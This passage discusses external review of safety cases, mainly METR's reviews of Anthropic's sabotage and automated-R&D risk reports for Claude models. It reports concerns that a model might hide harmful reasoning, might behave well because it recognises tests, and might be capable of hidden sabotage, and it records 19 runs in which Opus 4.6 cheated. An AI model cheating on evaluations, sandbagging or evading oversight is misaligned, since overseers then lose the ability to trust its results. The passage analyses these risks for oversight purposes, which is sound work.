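Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. A written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack, and newer methods require whoever writes the case to list reasons why each step might fail and to answer them. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases". Both sides argue mainly from examples. Comparing accident rates wouldn't easily settle the dispute, because industries that use safety cases differ from others in many ways.

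Capable outside reviewers can find real faults in a famous analysis. In 1978, the Lewis Committee reviewed the 1975 study of core melts in American reactors. Slovic and colleagues recount that the committee was certain the study's error bands were too narrow, partly because of inadequate data and poor statistics, but couldn't say by how much. Many of the reactors were already running by then. Outsiders were also late to find flaws in the collider safety arguments. They found the vacuum-decay flaw five years after the collider started.

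### Reviews of AI developers' risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes reports arguing that its models pose a very low risk of catastrophe. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these reports.

The first review, a pilot, was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Two more reviews covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also examined sabotage, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that the model could automate research.

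| Review | What the reviewers saw besides the public report | Main dispute | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, interviews with staff | Opus 4 might reason about harmful goals without writing it down | From 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9 |
| METR, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Opus 4.6 might behave well because it recognises tests | 2 significant and 6 minor issues removed |
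| METR, May 2026 | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results | A staff survey was weak evidence of low risk | 1 significant and 1 minor issue removed, in anticipation of revisions |

The staff survey shows what reviewers can learn from access to private material. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, each could have meant 1% or 49%. Three employees first said that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted only these five to clarify their answers, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the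 question. An outsider with only the public report could have criticised the 50% option if Anthropic had published it, but could not have discovered that an answer was missing.

The reviewers also used their own evidence. While measuring the models' capabilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though the procedures weren't identical. Together with other examples of bad behaviour, this made the reviewers doubt that Anthropic's tests would catch everything. Anthropic also told them that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable of hidden sabotage than reported. This slightly eased their worry about that ability, but also made them think it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

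METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews. In the two from 2026, it agreed partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks or months without a major incident. Without that record, METR would have been less confident about sabotage. On automated research, METR would likely have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

This makes the reviews a poor model for reviewing an unprecedented action. The reviewers found weaknesses in the argument, but they made up for them with evidence from the deployment itself. A chemist would be doing the same by approving the additive because the town had already been drinking it for two months. The reviews also don't show what share of faults reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many they missed.

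The reviewers were not fully independent either. They had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing from the May review, and METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked a review, but as long as a developer has a veto, the public can't be sure that published reviews are typical.

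METR has also assessed risk directly instead of reviewing a developer's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessor who starts with her own list of dangers is less likely to miss one that a developer has left out, as long as the companies give her enough access to investigate it.

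#### Who has to commission a review

Outside review of these reports was still largely optional in the summer of 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. He thinks it should at least request one next time.

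The laws and codes of 2025 also leave developers a good deal of choice. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how far they involve outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to independent evaluation of their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. An evaluator may also test a model without reviewing the developer's safety analysis. For example, she may measure how well the model writes malicious code but not check whether the developer's list of dangers is complete.

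### When a review is worth having

The best argument for external review is that an agent, however intelligent, can't find a missing cause by consulting the model that omits it. But this argument only supports review by someone who knows something the agent doesn't. A reviewer who has the same gaps will probably approve the plan, and the utility will then trust it more.

A weak review can increase the risk if it makes the analysts less careful. If reviewers catch 30% of flawed analyses, the benefit disappears once the share of analyses with flaws rises from 1% to about 1.4%. This is a realistic worry, since the people who had to produce or check the Nimrod's safety case were careless.

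Reviews also take time. METR shared a draft of its first review of Opus 4.6 after two weeks, but the second took about seven weeks from its official start to the final versions. In the utility's invented example, where a month's delay counts as a loss of 1 unit and a poisoning as a loss of 10,000, asking a reviewer first is better than dosing at once if the chance of harm is above about 0.03%. If the untreated water is making people ill and each month counts as a loss of 20 units, the month's delay alone raises this threshold to about 0.7%. Including the possibility that the reviewer objects raises it to about 0.9%, because the town would then keep its harmful water for the rest of the utility's ten-year planning period. An emergency can therefore justify skipping a review that would be sensible in ordinary times.

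The utility could also measure how good its reviewer is. METR recommends that Anthropic attack its own review processes to see what gets through, and a similar test would work for a safety analysis. If the engineers plant 20 errors in the file and the chemist finds six of them, along with three real errors, her detection rate is about 30%. The file therefore probably had around ten real errors, and about seven remain. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. It is probably too low, because the engineers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.
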